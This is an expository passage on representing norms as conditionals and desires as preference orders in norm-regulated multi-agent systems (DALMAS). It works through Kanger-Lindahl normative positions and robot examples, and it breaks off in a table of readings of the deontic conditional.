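# Representing norms as conditionals and desires as preference orders in artificial agents

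## How norms and preferences together determine an act

A norm-regulated agent is an artificial agent, such as a program or a robot, whose behaviour follows from a set of norms and a ranking of outcomes, which its designer specifies separately. The norms determine what the agent may, must and must not do in given circumstances, and the ranking represents its desires. At each step, the agent takes the permitted act that leads to the outcome it ranks highest. The approach draws on deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), decision theory, and the study of multi-agent systems, in which several agents act in one environment.

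*Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, by Jan Odelstad and Magnus Boman (2004), gives the fullest account of how norms and preferences together determine an act. Odelstad and Boman start from an old problem in social science, how individual autonomy can be compatible with group rationality, and narrow it to the technical problem of finding a formal framework that reconciles the two for artificial agents. They mean "norms for artificial agents" literally. They define a norm by its logical form rather than its function, so the same formula can express a norm for a person or a robot.

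### The parts of the method

A *state* is a full description of the system at one moment. It must include everything the agents can change and everything the norms refer to.

An *act* is a function that takes an agent and a state and returns the next state. The equation $a(\omega, s) = s^+$ means that if agent $\omega$ performs act $a$ in state $s$, the new state is $s^+$. "Go east" is therefore one act, even though the square a robot reaches depends on where it starts.

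A *situation*, written $\langle \omega, s \rangle$, is a state together with the agent whose turn it is to act. It includes the agent because two agents in the same state can differ in their available acts, duties and rankings.

A *norm* is a conditional. Its "if" part, the *ground*, describes the circumstances. Its "then" part, the *consequence*, gives the agent a *deontic position*: what it may, must or must not do about some state of affairs. In *Agents, Norms and Forest Cleaning*, a study of how robots might thin young forest, Odelstad (2007) gives norms this form: given that the present state has property P, the next state shall, may or may not have property Q. In one of his examples, if a patch of forest has only one undamaged tree of a desirable diameter, the robot shall save that tree.

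The consequence describes the next state without naming an act. To find out whether a norm prohibits felling a certain tree, one works out the resulting state and checks whether it has the forbidden property. A designer can therefore give the robot a new tool without writing new norms, as long as the existing ones cover the results the tool can have.

The *permissible set* contains the agent's available acts that no norm prohibits in the situation. The *preference structure* ranks all the available acts by the states they lead to, and "desire" here means only this ranking. In the simple version of the design, the ranking is a *weak order*, meaning that the agent can compare any two acts, ties are allowed, and the comparisons are transitive (if $a$ ranks at least as high as $b$, and $b$ at least as high as $c$, then $a$ ranks at least as high as $c$).

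The rule of choice then fits on one line. With $\Delta(\omega, s)$ for the permissible set and $x \succsim y$ for "$x$ ranks at least as high as $y$", the acts from which the agent chooses are

$$\Gamma(\omega, s) = \{x \in \Delta(\omega, s) : x \succsim y \text{ for all } y \in \Delta(\omega, s)\}.$$

Both $x$ and $y$ range over permissible acts only, so an agent never weighs the gain from a prohibited act against the norm that prohibits it, however large that gain would be.

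### Colour and Form, worked by hand

*jDALMAS* (Hjelmblom and Odelstad, 2009), a paper on software for building such agents, describes a system small enough to work through by hand. It has two agents, Chroma and Forma. Each is either black or white, and either a circle or a square, so the system has sixteen states. Each agent can perform two acts on itself, "change colour" and "change form". Chroma prefers to change colour, and Forma prefers to change form.

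One norm regulates them both: the agent to move must not act so that the two agents end up with the same colour and the same form. In symbols,

$$\text{Diff}(\omega_1, \omega_2) \rightarrow \neg\text{May Do}(\omega_1, \text{Eq}(\omega_1, \omega_2)),$$

where "Do" stands for "sees to it that" and "Eq" for having identical attributes. The ground, "Diff", is easy to misread. It means that $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are two distinct agents, whatever they look like. That seems too obvious to write down, but the norm fails without it. The variables range over all agents, and Chroma always has the same attributes as Chroma. With no ground to exclude that pairing, the norm would prohibit every act.

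Suppose Chroma is a black circle, Forma is a white circle, and it is Chroma's turn. Chroma's first choice is to change colour, but that would make it a white circle, exactly like Forma, so the norm prohibits it. Changing form would make Chroma a black square, which differs from Forma in both attributes. This is the only act in the permissible set, so Chroma changes form.

If the two agents alternate, the next moves go like this:

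| Move | Agent | Chroma / Forma before the move | Result of the agent's first choice | Act taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chroma | black circle / white circle | two white circles: prohibited | change form |
| 2 | Forma | black square / white circle | black square / white square: permissible | change form |
| 3 | Chroma | black square / white square | two white squares: prohibited | change form |
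| 4 | Forma | black circle / white square | black circle / white circle: permissible | change form |

After the fourth move, the system is back where it began, with Chroma to act, and the cycle repeats forever. Chroma never changes colour, although it prefers to at every turn, while Forma always gets its first choice.

The norm is worded identically for both agents, but the starting state determines which one it can affect. Each act changes one attribute of one agent, so the number of attributes in which the two differ alternates between odd and even. An agent can make the two identical only when they differ in exactly one attribute, so the norm can affect only the agent that acts when this number is odd. If Forma had begun as a white square, the two would have differed in both attributes at Chroma's turn. Chroma would then have changed colour every time, and the norm would have blocked Forma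 at each of its turns.

Chroma's ranking also shows why a preference structure belongs to a situation rather than to the agent. As a black circle, Chroma ranks becoming a white circle (a change of colour) above becoming a black square (a change of form). As a white square, it reverses this order, because becoming a black square is now the change of colour. No fixed ranking of states gives both results, so the design lets the ranking vary with the situation. It also allows the more usual arrangement, in which one utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every state, produces the ranking in every situation.

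### The design in outline

Odelstad and Boman call the general design a DALMAS, short for "deontic-action-logic based multi-agent system". Seven components define it, and two more make it deterministic, so the starting situation fixes everything that follows.

| Component | What it supplies | In Colour and Form |
|---|---|---|
| $\Omega$ | the agents | Chroma and Forma |
| $S$ | the states | sixteen combinations of attributes |
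| $A$ | the acts | change colour, change form |
| $\mathcal{A}(\omega, s)$ | the acts feasible for an agent in a state | always both |
| $\Delta(\omega, s)$ | the permissible set, in a simple DALMAS | the acts that do not make the two identical |
| $\Pi(\omega, s)$ | the preference structure | colour first for Chroma, form first for Forma |
| $\Gamma(\omega, s)$ | the best permissible acts | one act in every situation |
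| $\tau$ | the turn order | Chroma, Forma, Chroma, and so on |
| $\gamma$ | a tie-breaker among equally good acts | never needed |

A norm-regulated DALMAS is one in which a system of norms determines $\Delta$. The nine components together define a single function that takes each situation to the next by finding the permissible set, keeping its best members, breaking any tie, performing the act and passing the turn. Applying the function repeatedly gives a *run*, such as the four moves in the table above. The procedure needs at least one permissible act in each situation. Colour and Form always has one because its norm can rule out at most one of the two acts, but in richer systems some situations may have none.

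### What an agent can do and what it may do

In the outline, $\mathcal{A}(\omega, s)$ is the set of acts the agent can perform in a state, and $\Delta(\omega, s)$ is the set of acts it is permitted to perform. Odelstad and Boman's main example is a team of robots collecting nuclear waste on a grid of squares. A robot on the eastern edge cannot go east, because the move would take it off the grid. In Hjelmblom and Odelstad's version, the only norm prohibits moving to an occupied square. A robot in the middle of the grid with another robot on the next square to the east can go east, but it is not permitted to.

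Neither robot goes east, and a spectator could not tell the two cases apart by behaviour alone. The distinction matters to the designer, who can change what the robots may do by rewriting the norms, without altering the grid and motors that determine what they can do. Hjelmblom and Odelstad propose experiments along these lines, running the same agents under different norms and comparing how well the group performs.

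Odelstad and Boman use the German word *Spielraum*, room for manoeuvre, to describe the part that norms play. Every feasible act is permissible at the start, and norms only remove acts from that set. The agent then chooses among the remaining acts according to its preferences. Odelstad expects that in many situations the norms will leave the forest robots several ways of clearing a patch of ground, and that the choice between them will have to be based on utility. The norms can also leave only one permissible act, as they did for Chroma, and then the agent's preference ranking makes no difference.

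### What the design assumes

Odelstad and Boman present the DALMAS as a simplification, meant for conceptual study and computer simulation, and some of the simplifications are large.

Agents act one at a time, by a common clock, although real robots do not take turns. To partly address this, Odelstad and Boman suggest giving the agents a "pass" act, by which an agent does nothing, and making the clock cycles very short. The behaviour then comes close to that of agents who act whenever they are ready. Turn-taking also leaves no doubt about who caused a change. If only Chroma has moved, any difference between the old state and the new one is Chroma's doing. *Norm-Regulation of Agent Systems* (Hjelmblom 2015), a thesis that develops the design further, defends its reading of the norms for systems of this kind, where each transition is deterministic and results from one agent's act.

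Odelstad and Boman cite the statistician Leonard Savage for the idea of an act as a function. Savage defined an act as something that attaches a consequence to each state of the world, and he wanted the definition for choices made without knowing which state is the actual one. The DALMAS also treats acts as functions, but it assumes that the agent knows the actual state. Each act therefore has a certain result, and the agent ranks its acts by the states they will produce, without using probabilities.

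The norms and the rankings also refer directly to a single global state, so no agent can be mistaken about whether the ground of a norm holds. This is a strong assumption for a forest robot, which Odelstad describes as having to decide with information only about its neighbourhood and the area already cleared. Memory is less of a difficulty, because a designer who wants norms or rankings to depend on the past can write the system's history into the state.

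Agents in a DALMAS cannot break its norms. Odelstad and Boman compare these norms to constitutive rules, which define an activity as the rules of chess define legal moves. To represent a law that people sometimes violate, the designer can leave the violation among the permissible acts and add a norm that gives other agents the right to punish it.

### Where the parts came from

The idea that norms and preferences together determine an act comes from economics. Economists traditionally explained a consumer's behaviour by a utility function alone. By the time Odelstad and Boman wrote, a growing number of researchers were studying how norms, including legal rules, restrict the behaviour that the utility function would otherwise produce. Odelstad later called a human whose behaviour depends on both utility and norms "norm-regulated *Homo oeconomicus*", and an artificial agent of the same kind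 "*Agent oeconomicus norma*".

The vocabulary for consequences comes from the logic of law. In 1957 the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger combined an operator for "it shall be that" with one for "sees to it that" to state exactly who must bring about what. According to Marek Sergot's handbook chapter on the theory, *Normative Positions*, the aim was to make precise the scheme of rights and duties that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld had published in 1913. Hohfeld distinguished four relations between two parties with respect to an act, and Kanger's method produced 26. Lars Lindahl extended the work in 1977 and arrived at 35, or 127 on a finer division. Odelstad and Boman use only the simplest of Lindahl's systems, which considers one agent at a time and has seven positions.

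The treatment of a norm as a link also comes from *Normative Systems* (1971), by Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, which describes a normative system as a deductive mechanism that correlates cases with solutions by deriving normative statements from descriptions of circumstances. *An essay on msic-systems* (Odelstad 2009) illustrates this with the norm that anyone who has promised to pay someone a sum has an obligation to pay it. If Ann has promised to pay Bo ten dollars, it follows from the norm that she has an obligation to pay him ten dollars. The norm also applies to kinds of case. If signing a certain contract implies promising to pay, the norm links signing it to the obligation to pay, even before anyone has signed.

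Boman contributed experience with artificial agents. In work published in 1999, he described agents that take advice from a separate decision module. Norms act as global constraints in this module, so it never recommends an act that violates one. Those agents had to handle vague information, risk and uncertainty, which the DALMAS leaves out. The waste-collecting robots come from the same work.

Kanger and Lindahl's theory describes the positions an agent can occupy, but it does not by itself specify which circumstances lead to which position. Alchourrón and Bulygin's account links circumstances to solutions. Lindahl and Odelstad (2004), in *Normative positions within an algebraic approach to normative systems*, set out to combine the two in one algebraic theory. Odelstad and Boman took their representation of norms from that line of work.

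## Writing a rule as a circumstance and a deontic position

Rules in ordinary language are rarely stated as simple conditionals. Many use "only if", "never" or "always", and a word such as "may" usually specifies only part of what an agent is free to do. Odelstad and Boman show how to turn such rules into norms, using eight rules that limit how near their waste-collecting robots, the collectors, may come to one another. They chose the rules for their logical form and do not defend them as sensible rules for collecting waste. Some of them turn out to be odd.

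Each collector stands on one square of a grid and moves one square north, south, east or west at a time. Around it lies a protected block of nine squares, three by three, with the collector in the middle. The number of squares that two blocks share depends only on how far apart the two collectors stand:

| | 0 columns apart | 1 column apart | 2 columns apart | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 rows apart** | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
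| **1 row apart** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **2 rows apart** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **3 or more** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A move changes one of the two distances by one, so it shifts the pair by at most one cell in this table, never diagonally. The three-by-three block is a Moore neighbourhood, which Odelstad and Boman mistakenly call a von Neumann neighbourhood. A von Neumann neighbourhood has only five squares, a central square and the four that share an edge with it, so two of them could never have six or nine squares in common.

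In the eight rules, $\omega_1$ is the collector about to move and $\omega_2$ is another collector:

- **n1.** If the blocks do not overlap, $\omega_1$ may not move so that they share two or three squares.
- **n2.** If the blocks do not overlap, $\omega_1$ may move so that they share no squares or one.
- **n3.** If the blocks share one or two squares, $\omega_1$ may move so that they share any number.
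- **n4.** $\omega_1$ may move so that the blocks share six squares only if they already share at least four.
- **n5.** If the blocks share four squares, $\omega_1$ shall move so that they do not share three.
- **n6.** If the blocks share six squares, $\omega_1$ must move so that they still share at least four.
- **n7.** $\omega_1$ may never move so that the blocks share nine squares.
- **n8.** $\omega_1$ may always move so that the blocks share no squares.

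### From a sentence to a pair

Let $Lap_i(x, y)$ mean that the blocks of collectors $x$ and $y$ share exactly $i$ squares. If $x$ is the collector about to move and "Do" again stands for "sees to it that", rule n1 becomes

$$\forall x, y: Lap_0(x, y) \rightarrow \neg\text{May Do}(x, Lap_2(x, y) \lor Lap_3(x, y)).$$

The quantifier at the front makes the rule hold for every choice of collectors. If three other collectors are nearby, the one about to move has to check n1 against each of them, and a move is ruled out if it breaks the rule for even one.

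The formula has the general form $\forall x_1, \dots, x_\nu: p(x_1, \dots, x_\nu) \rightarrow q(x_1, \dots, x_\nu)$, where $p$ and $q$ are *conditions*, which are true or false of agents, such as "being the owner of". Once both conditions have names, the variables add no information, so Odelstad and Boman write the norm as the ordered pair $\langle p, q \rangle$, where $p$ is the ground and $q$ is the consequence.

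Leaving out the variables is safe only if the places the two conditions share stand for the same agents in the same order. In the rule that whoever borrows money must repay it, the ground is "$x_1$ has lent money to $x_2$", and the consequence is "$x_2$ shall see to it that $x_1$ gets the money back". If the designer defines the consequence with the two places swapped, the pair looks the same, but now the lender has to pay the borrower. The two conditions can have different numbers of places, so a ground about two people can lead to a consequence that mentions only one of them.

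The definition of $Lap$ also needs correcting. Odelstad and Boman define the *n-surrounding* of a square as all the squares at most $n$ columns and $n$ rows away, so the protected block is the 1-surrounding. Their printed definition makes $Lap_j$ true when the two collectors' *j*-surroundings have exactly $j$ squares in common, but it should use the 1-surrounding for every $j$. As printed, $Lap_0$ compares only the squares the two collectors stand on. These are never the same, so $Lap_0$ would be true of every pair, and n1 would apply even to collectors standing side by side.

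A norm in this form contains no individual names. Lars Lindahl and Jan Odelstad insist in their chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues (2013), that sentences with such names do not belong in a system of general rules. The norm about promises, for instance, only links promising to owing, and to apply it to Ann and Bo, someone has to put in their names.

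Suppose it is Robot 1's turn among the collectors. Robot 2 is three columns east in the same row, and Robot 3 is one column west and one row north. The blocks of Robots 1 and 2 do not overlap, so n1 yields the statement that Robot 1 may not see to it that they share two or three squares. Moving east would make them share three. The blocks of Robots 1 and 3 share four squares, so n5 yields a further statement about Robot 1. Both statements describe Robot 1's current deontic position and may cease to hold when a robot moves, but n1 and n5 do not change. Odelstad and Boman therefore distinguish a normative system from a list of the positions that particular agents happen to occupy.

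The form also removes an ambiguity about timing. In his chapter of the same handbook, Marek Sergot imagines a rule that allows Alice to park if, and only if, it is raining. If parking takes several minutes, ordinary language leaves open whether it must be raining when she starts, when she finishes or throughout. In a DALMAS, an act takes exactly one step, and the ground concerns the state before the act and the consequence the state after it.

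### "Only if", "never" and "always"

Rules n1, n2, n3, n5 and n6 already begin with "if". The other three need rewriting.

Rule n4 has the form "may A only if B". The part after "only if" is a necessary condition for the permission, so the rule amounts to "if not B, then may not A":

$$\neg Lap_4 \land \neg Lap_6 \land \neg Lap_9 \rightarrow \neg\text{May Do}(\omega_1, Lap_6).$$

The overlap can only be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9 squares, so the ground covers every case of fewer than four. Although n4 uses the word "may", it permits nothing, and it leaves open whether collectors whose blocks share four squares may move to share six. The rewriting relies on contraposition (from "if A then B" to "if not B then not A"), which is valid for the ordinary conditional of logic but not for some other readings of "if".

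A rule with "never" or "always" applies in all circumstances, so its ground must be true in all of them. For n8, Odelstad and Boman use $\top$, a condition that holds of any agents in any state. For n7, they use $\omega_1 \neq \omega_2$, which serves the same purpose as "Diff" in Colour and Form. The inequality is necessary because a block always shares nine squares with itself.

Rules n1 to n6 do not need the inequality, because if $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the same collector, the overlap is nine squares and none of these rules' grounds is true. Strictly, n8 should have the inequality too, because as written it permits a collector to move so that its block shares no squares with itself. The omission is harmless because a permission removes no acts.

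### Shall, May and Do

In Kanger's notation, "Shall $p$" means that it shall be the case that $p$, and "Do$(x, d)$" means that agent $x$ sees to it that $d$. A "Do" formula specifies which agent is responsible for the result, but not how the agent brings it about, and it applies whether or not the agent intended the result. "May $p$" is short for "not Shall not-$p$".

The power of the notation comes from the places where a "not" can go. Let $d$ be "the fence is up":

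- $\text{Shall Do}(x, d)$: $x$ must see to it that the fence is up.
- $\text{Shall Do}(x, \neg d)$: $x$ must see to it that the fence is not up.
- $\text{Shall}\,\neg\text{Do}(x, d)$: $x$ must not be the one who sees to it that the fence is up, though somebody else may be.
- $\neg\text{Shall Do}(x, d)$: $x$ has no duty to see to it that the fence is up.

The English sentence "she shall not have the fence up" could mean the second or the third of these, and a designer has to decide which.

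Kanger assumed five postulates, which he considered acceptable in most contexts. The arrow $\Rightarrow$ stands for logical consequence and $\Leftrightarrow$ for logical equivalence.

1. If $p \Rightarrow q$, then $\text{Shall } p \Rightarrow \text{Shall } q$. Whatever follows from something that shall be so shall also be so.
2. $\text{Shall } p \land \text{Shall } q \Rightarrow \text{Shall}(p \land q)$. Separate requirements add up to a joint one.
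3. $\text{Shall } p \Rightarrow \neg\text{Shall } \neg p$. Nothing is both required and forbidden.
4. If $p \Leftrightarrow q$, then $\text{Do}(x, p) \Leftrightarrow \text{Do}(x, q)$. Rewording a result does not change who sees to it.
5. $\text{Do}(x, p) \Rightarrow p$. If an agent sees to it that $p$, then $p$ is true, so "Do" covers only successful action.

The postulates for "Shall" are essentially those of standard deontic logic, which philosophers have criticised for decades. Sergot considers its faults fairly harmless here, because the theory of positions uses it only in restricted ways. The postulates for "Do" are deliberately weak. They do not imply, for instance, that someone who sees to it that the fence is white also sees to it that there is a fence. Logicians disagree about what more to assume about "sees to it that", and the weak postulates are compatible with most of their proposals.

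Literally, $\text{Shall Do}(x, d)$ means that it shall be the case that $x$ sees to it that $d$, which is a requirement on how things are. It is disputed whether this is the same as $x$ having a duty. Sergot adds that the formula does not capture some kinds of obligation, such as being accountable for ensuring that something is the case.

### Seven positions

For any state of affairs $d$, an agent does exactly one of three things: it sees to it that $d$, sees to it that not-$d$, or does neither. Odelstad and Boman, following Lindahl, call an agent $x$ that does neither *passive* and write this as Pass$(x, d)$. An agent cannot see to it both that $d$ and that not-$d$, because by postulate 5 $d$ and not-$d$ would then both be true.

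A complete description of what the agent may do about $d$ therefore answers three yes-or-no questions: may it see to it that $d$, may it stay passive, and may it see to it that not-$d$? Of the eight combinations of answers, the one with three noes is contradictory. Three noes would require the agent not to see to it that $d$, not to stay passive and not to see to it that not-$d$. By postulate 2, all three would be required together, which is a contradiction because they cannot all be fulfilled. Anything follows from a contradiction, so by postulate 1 everything would be required, including both $d$ and not-$d$, which postulate 3 excludes.

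Seven combinations remain, which Lindahl numbered T1 to T7:

| Position | May see to it that $d$? | May stay passive? | May see to it that not-$d$? | If $d$ is "the fence is up" | Same as, for not-$d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | yes | yes | yes | The agent is free in every respect. | T1 |
| T2 | yes | yes | no | It may see to it that the fence is up, or leave the matter alone. | T4 |
| T3 | yes | no | yes | It must settle the matter, one way or the other. | T3 |
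| T4 | no | yes | yes | It may see to it that the fence is not up, or leave the matter alone. | T2 |
| T5 | yes | no | no | It must see to it that the fence is up. | T7 |
| T6 | no | yes | no | It must leave the matter alone. | T6 |
| T7 | no | no | yes | It must see to it that the fence is not up. | T5 |

The last column follows from the three answers, because replacing $d$ by not-$d$ swaps the first and third answers and leaves the second unchanged. The answers for T1, T3 and T6 are the same in either order, so these types do not change. T2 and T4 swap, as do T5 and T7. A duty to see to it that the fence is not up can therefore be written either as T5 for "the fence is not up" or as T7 for "the fence is up".

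T5, T6 and T7 have short forms because each allows only one of the three kinds of conduct. T5 is $\text{Shall Do}(x, d)$, T6 is $\text{Shall Pass}(x, d)$ and T7 is $\text{Shall Do}(x, \neg d)$.

T6 and T3 are less familiar than plain duties, but both occur in real institutions. Lindahl and Odelstad's example of T6 is the publication of a paper by Sergot in Sweden, which the Swedish government may neither bring about nor prevent under Swedish law. Sergot's example of T3 is a judge who may send a prisoner to prison or ensure that the prisoner does not go, but may not leave the matter undecided. Kanger's own analysis gave six positions for one agent. He considered permissions and duties to see to it that $d$ or that not-$d$, but not, separately, whether the agent may be passive, so his analysis does not distinguish the judge's position from T1, in which the agent is entirely free.

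### Translating the collectors' rules

Each position fixes the answers to all three questions, but a rule in ordinary language usually fixes only one. "May see to it that $d$" requires a yes in the first column and leaves the other two open, so it means T1, T2, T3 or T5. "May not see to it that $d$" covers the remaining three positions, T4, T6 or T7. "Shall see to it that $d$" fixes all three answers, so it means only T5.

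Applied to the eight rules, this gives Odelstad and Boman's translation:

| Rule | Ground | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | $Lap_0$ | T4, T6 or T7 for $Lap_2$; T4, T6 or T7 for $Lap_3$ |
| n2 | $Lap_0$ | T1, T2, T3 or T5 for $Lap_0$; T1, T2, T3 or T5 for $Lap_1$ |
| n3 | $Lap_1$; separately, $Lap_2$ | T1, T2, T3 or T5 for $Lap_j$, for each $j$ from 0 to 9 |
| n4 | $\neg Lap_4 \land \neg Lap_6 \land \neg Lap_9$ | T7 for $Lap_6$ |
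| n5 | $Lap_4$ | T7 for $Lap_3$ |
| n6 | $Lap_6$ | T5 for $Lap_4 \lor Lap_6 \lor Lap_9$ |
| n7 | $\omega_1 \neq \omega_2$ | T7 for $Lap_9$ |
| n8 | $\top$ | T1, T2, T3 or T5 for $Lap_0$ |

Odelstad and Boman list eight rules as eleven entries because they split n1, n2 and n3 in two, each for a different reason. Rule n3 has an "or" in its ground, and "if A or B, then C" is equivalent to "if A, then C" together with "if B, then C". Rule n2 has an "or" in a permission. Someone who may have tea or coffee may have tea and may also have coffee, so the "or" becomes two permissions that both hold.

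Splitting n1 is harder to justify. Kanger's postulates allow only logically equivalent results to replace each other inside "Do", so we cannot use them to derive "may not see to it that A" from "may not see to it that A or B". The split is still safe here because, when the blocks do not overlap, both versions exclude the same moves, namely those after which the blocks share two or three squares.

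Two entries, those for rules n4 and n7, are stronger than the rules they translate. Both are plain "may not" rules, so their consequence should be T4 or T6 or T7, but Odelstad and Boman write only T7. T7 is a duty to see to it that the condition is false, which neither rule imposes.

The difference does not affect the collectors. In Odelstad and Boman's scheme, T4 excludes acts that make $d$ true when it was false, T6 excludes acts that change $d$ either way, and T7 excludes acts after which $d$ is true. If $d$ starts out false, all three exclude the same acts. In both n4 and n7, $d$ is false whenever the ground holds. The ground of n4 explicitly rules out an overlap of six squares. In n7, the two collectors are distinct, and distinct collectors never stand on the same square, so their blocks cannot share nine squares.

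A collector's block shares nine squares with itself before and after every move, so without the inequality in n7, T7 would prohibit every act, while T4 and T6 would prohibit none.

Only n4, n5, n6 and n7 are elementary norms, with a single position as the consequence. Odelstad and Boman's definition of a prohibited act uses only elementary norms, so it does not cover n1, the rule that keeps collectors from approaching each other. The reasoning about n4 suggests a way to replace n1 with elementary norms. The ground of n1 is $Lap_0$, which makes $Lap_2$ and $Lap_3$ false, so a designer could exclude the same moves with two elementary norms by writing T7 for each of $Lap_2$ and $Lap_3$.

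### What the translation brings to light

Odelstad and Boman remark that the combined effect of even this primitive set of rules is hard to see. Once the rules are written as pairs, we can check them against each other and find that they are inconsistent. If the blocks share one square, n3 permits the collector to make them share any number of squares, including six and nine. But n4 forbids six in that case, and n7 always forbids nine.

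Rules n6 and n8 also contradict each other, which takes a short derivation to see. Suppose the blocks share six squares.

1. By n6, $\omega_1$ shall see to it that they share at least four.
2. Whatever an agent sees to is true (postulate 5), so by postulate 1 it shall be the case that they share at least four.
3. Blocks that share at least four squares do not share zero, so by postulate 1 it shall be the case that they do not share zero.
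4. If they do not share zero squares, then $\omega_1$ has not seen to it that they do (postulate 5 again). By postulate 1, it shall be the case that $\omega_1$ does not see to it.
5. That is the definition of "may not", but by n8 $\omega_1$ always may.

The contradictions do not alter what the collectors do, because they concern moves that nobody can make in one step. According to the table of distances, one move cannot take a pair from one or two shared squares to six or nine, or from six to zero. A designer can remove both contradictions by limiting n3 to overlaps of zero to four squares and adding to n8 the condition that the blocks do not share six squares.

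The same table shows that n5 has no effect, because one move from an overlap of four squares leads to an overlap of two or six, never three. Oddly, rule n6 stops a collector standing directly beside another from backing away. Backing away would leave three shared squares, and the rule allows only a sidestep, which leaves four.

### Whose turn it is

All eight rules concern the collector about to move, but $Lap_0$ does not specify whose turn it is. Odelstad and Boman therefore add an operator, M, that gives a condition one more place at the end. $M Lap_0(\omega_1, \omega_2, \omega_3)$ is true when the blocks of $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ do not overlap and it is $\omega_3$'s turn. They also give each position an extra last place, for the agent who holds it. An elementary norm has the form $\langle Mc, T_i d \rangle$, which means that whenever $c$ holds of certain agents and it is $\omega$'s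 turn, $\omega$ has position $T_i$ with regard to $d$ holding of those agents in the next state.

This brings back the problem of matching variables, because the form does not require $\omega_3$ to be one of the two collectors. Read literally, n1 also applies to a third collector that moves while the other two stand still. This makes no difference here because the third collector's move cannot change how far the others' blocks overlap.

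In other systems it would matter, and Hjelmblom (2014), in *Normative Positions within Norm-Regulated Transition System Situations*, gives an example in which it does. It is an adaptation of Lindahl and Odelstad's rules for the owners of neighbouring land. There are two estates, Whiteacre and Blackacre, each with a main building, and a fence may surround both. The ground of each norm is a pattern of ownership, and the consequence combines three positions:

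| The agent to move owns | Whiteacre's building is white | Blackacre's building is white | A fence surrounds both estates |
|---|---|---|---|
| both estates | T1 | T1 | T1 |
| only Whiteacre | T1 | T6 | T4 |
| only Blackacre | T6 | T1 | T4 |
| neither | T6 | T6 | T6 |

An owner may choose the colour of their own building but must not interfere with the colour of the neighbour's. The owner of a single estate may prevent the shared fence or do nothing about it, but may not have it built, because it would also enclose the neighbour's land.

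Suppose Alice owns only Whiteacre, Charlie owns nothing, and it is Charlie's turn. "Owns only Whiteacre" has one place, for the owner, and M adds another, for the mover. Alice can fill the first and Charlie the second, so the norm gives Charlie an owner's freedom to paint Alice's house. Hjelmblom avoids this with a variant of M that requires the owner and the mover to be the same agent.

The example also shows a limit of describing results rather than acts. Lindahl and Odelstad's version was about erecting a fence, while Hjelmblom's is about there being a fence. As Hjelmblom notes, these mean different things, yet the theory of positions represents both with the same kind of formula. Lindahl and Odelstad had already ended their 2004 paper with a small legal system that has the same structure, in which descriptive conditions lead to normative positions.

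### Finer vocabularies

Kanger's operators can distinguish more than seven positions. Passivity covers two circumstances, one in which the fence is up but the agent did not see to that, and one in which it is not up but the agent did not see to that. Sergot treats these separately, which gives four kinds of conduct instead of three. A position is determined by which of the four are permitted, and at least one must be, so there are $2^4 - 1 = 15$ positions. T3, T5 and T7 do not permit passivity, so they are unchanged. T1, T2, T4 and T6 each divide into three, depending on whether the agent may be passive in both circumstances, only when $d$ is true, or only when $d$ is false.

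The finer division can matter in practice. Suppose a neighbour may put up a fence, may remove it and may leave the matter alone, which is T1. A rule could still require that any fence be her doing. She may then be passive only when there is no fence. One of Sergot's fifteen positions can express this restriction, which T1 cannot.

The drawback of Sergot's method is that the number of positions grows rapidly. For $m$ agents and $n$ states of affairs, it yields $2^{2^{(m+1)n}} - 1$ positions. One agent and one state of affairs give 15, two agents and one state of affairs give 255, and one agent and two states of affairs give 65,535. Such a list is too long for anyone to read through and choose from. Sergot has built a program that narrows it down through a series of questions. In his example of a university car park, about two dozen answers were enough to fix one position for two car owners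 and three cars.

Lindahl's extension to two agents is useful because many rights involve one person's freedom and another person's duty. If Ann has a right to put up a fence on the boundary, then she may see to it that there is a fence, and her neighbour Bo may not see to it that there is none. Describing this right requires both Ann's and Bo's positions with regard to the same state of affairs. Seven positions for each make 49 combinations, of which 14 are contradictory. For example, Ann cannot have a duty to see to it that the fence is up while Bo may see to it that it is not. The other 35 are Lindahl's two-agent positions.

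Lindahl's longer list of 127 also covers what the two may do in combination. Ann and Bo might have a duty to see to it between them that there is a fence, although neither has that duty alone:

$$\text{Shall}(\text{Do}(a, d) \lor \text{Do}(b, d)) \land \neg\text{Shall Do}(a, d) \land \neg\text{Shall Do}(b, d).$$

No pair of separate positions expresses this. Each agent has three kinds of conduct, which gives nine combinations for the two agents. Two of these are impossible because one agent would see to it that $d$ while the other saw to it that not-$d$. Seven remain, so the same count as before gives $2^7 - 1 = 127$ positions.

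Odelstad and Boman explain how to add two-agent positions to their design. The operator would have two extra places instead of one, for the party who has the position and the counterparty. They expect this to make the design stronger and more flexible.

The two-agent positions still do not fully capture a claim of one party against another. If Bo owes it to Ann to leave the fence alone, Ann has a standing in the matter that a passer-by lacks, but she does not appear in $\text{Shall}\,\neg\text{Do}(b, \neg d)$. Sergot describes two accounts of that standing. In the first, the counterparty is the person who can take legal action if the duty is not fulfilled, but people can also bring legal actions that have no merit. In the second, the counterparty is the person who benefits from the duty, but this account needs an explanation of what counts as benefiting.

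In 1994, Lindahl proposed a definition that Sergot considers promising. It introduces a basic statement, that one person *is wronged by* another. Bo owes it to Ann that $d$ if, necessarily, Ann is wronged by Bo whenever $d$ is not the case. With some further assumptions about "Do" and necessity, the definition yields the plausible result that if Bo owes it to Ann to see to it that $d$, then Ann owes it to Bo not to see to it that not-$d$.

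## Exceptions, broken duties and the choice of conditional

The translation of the collectors' rules used *material implication*, the arrow of ordinary logic, which is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Deontic logicians have argued since the 1960s about whether that arrow suits norms. The answer matters because most real rulebooks contain rules about what to do once someone has broken another rule, as well as rules with exceptions.

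### Five readings of "if"

A modeller can read a rule of the form "if A, then it ought to be that B" in at least five ways, which differ in what follows from the rule. *Factual detachment* means concluding that B ought to be so from the rule and the fact that A is so. *Deontic detachment* means drawing the same conclusion from the rule and the premise that A *ought* to be so.

| Reading | Form | Factual detachment | Deontic detachment |
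|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the obligation is inside the "then" part | $A \rightarrow \text{Shall } B$ | yes | no |
| Wide: the obligation covers the whole implication | $\text{Shall}(A \rightarrow B)$ | no | yes |
| Pair: the norm is neither true nor false | $(A, B)$ | yes | optional |
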